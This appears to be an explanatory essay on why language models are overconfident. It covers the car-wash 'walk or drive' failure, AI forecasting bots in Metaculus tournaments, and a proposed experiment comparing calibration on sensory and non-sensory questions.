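Early in 2026, a question about a car wash became a popular demonstration of what language models supposedly miss by not living in the world. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that a Mastodon user told four chatbots he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home.

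*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six versions of the question. Six of the models gave walking, the wrong answer, the higher probability every time. It was on average between about 9 and a million times as probable as the right answer, which is extreme overconfidence about an everyday physical situation.

The short distance seems to have led the models to favour walking. When the researchers hid or contradicted it, every model shifted towards driving. The purpose of the trip also had some effect, since the models leaned less towards walking to the car wash than to a coffee shop, but the distance outweighed it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the model gives too much weight to a number in the question and too little to an unstated requirement, in this case that the car has to be at the car wash.

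The models also had the knowledge they needed. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in 100 out of 100 trials when a short prompt told it how to structure its reasoning. With the same instructions inside two longer prompts, it did so in 0 out of 20 and 6 out of 20 trials. The model had the same access to cars in every trial, so access can't explain the difference. Practical experience might make people less likely to make this mistake, but the model failed to use what it had already learned.

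### Forecasting from the news

Forecasting tests whether a system can judge its own uncertainty about the world when it can't observe the answer. In tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI bots and professional forecasters give probabilities for future outcomes, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them.

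Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The small difference doesn't prove that the two groups are equally good, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from a separate test against human forecasters with excellent records.

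The bots don't perceive any of these events directly, but they search the news, and the winner in spring 2026 also took screenshots of the web pages that would settle the questions. The professionals also work mostly from other people's reports, and the best bots now turn such reports into probabilities about as well as the professionals do.

We shouldn't expect the same calibration from an ordinary chatbot, because the tournament asks for probabilities and penalises false certainty. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Taking the median forecast of ten bots on yes-or-no questions removes extreme individual opinions. The choice of bots matters too, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points per question below the professionals in summer. But these methods all reduce overconfidence without enabling a model to perceive the world.

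Search and other tools address two of the three routes directly, because they supply missing information and let a model check a statement. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Oppenheimer, one of the researchers behind the sketch experiment, told Bittel that a chatbot asked for London's population would search the web and give a perfect answer with perfect calibration. That is probably too optimistic for harder questions, where sources disagree or the search finds nothing.

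Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that search and tools make a system more convincing, not more knowledgeable. If so, search should raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same questions with and without search and comparing the gap between confidence and accuracy. The forecasting results count against the prediction, since a bot that gained more confidence than accuracy from the news would lose points.

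### An experiment that would separate the explanations

No study seems to have compared how well models are calibrated on sensory and non-sensory questions of equal difficulty. The difficulty must be equal because models tend to be overconfident on hard questions of any kind. If a model does badly on questions about smell and is also overconfident about them, the difficulty alone could explain the overconfidence.

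The experiment could work as follows:

1. Researchers write multiple-choice questions in words alone. Half concern sensations, such as which of two fabrics feels rougher, and half concern other facts, such as which of two treaties came first. *PerceptualQA*, a set of questions about perception from *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), could provide some of the sensory ones.
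2. A model answers every question many times. The researchers pair each sensory question with a non-sensory one that the model gets right equally often.
3. In new trials, the model answers again and states a probability. The researchers subtract its accuracy from its average confidence, separately for each kind of question. They need new trials because some questions will have qualified for a pair by luck.
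4. They repeat the test with a version of the model that has also learned from images but is otherwise as similar as possible.

If a lack of perception causes overconfidence, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy should be wider for sensory questions than for others. Training on images should then narrow the gap for questions about colour and shape, but not for those about smell. If the cause is scoring that rewards guesses, the gap should be about the same for sensory and other questions, and for models trained with and without images. If models are overconfident because they copy the confidence of writers, the gap should depend on how confidently people write about each subject, so researchers would also need to measure how often writers hedge.

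With 1,000 questions of each kind and an accuracy of about 70%, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points between the two gaps.
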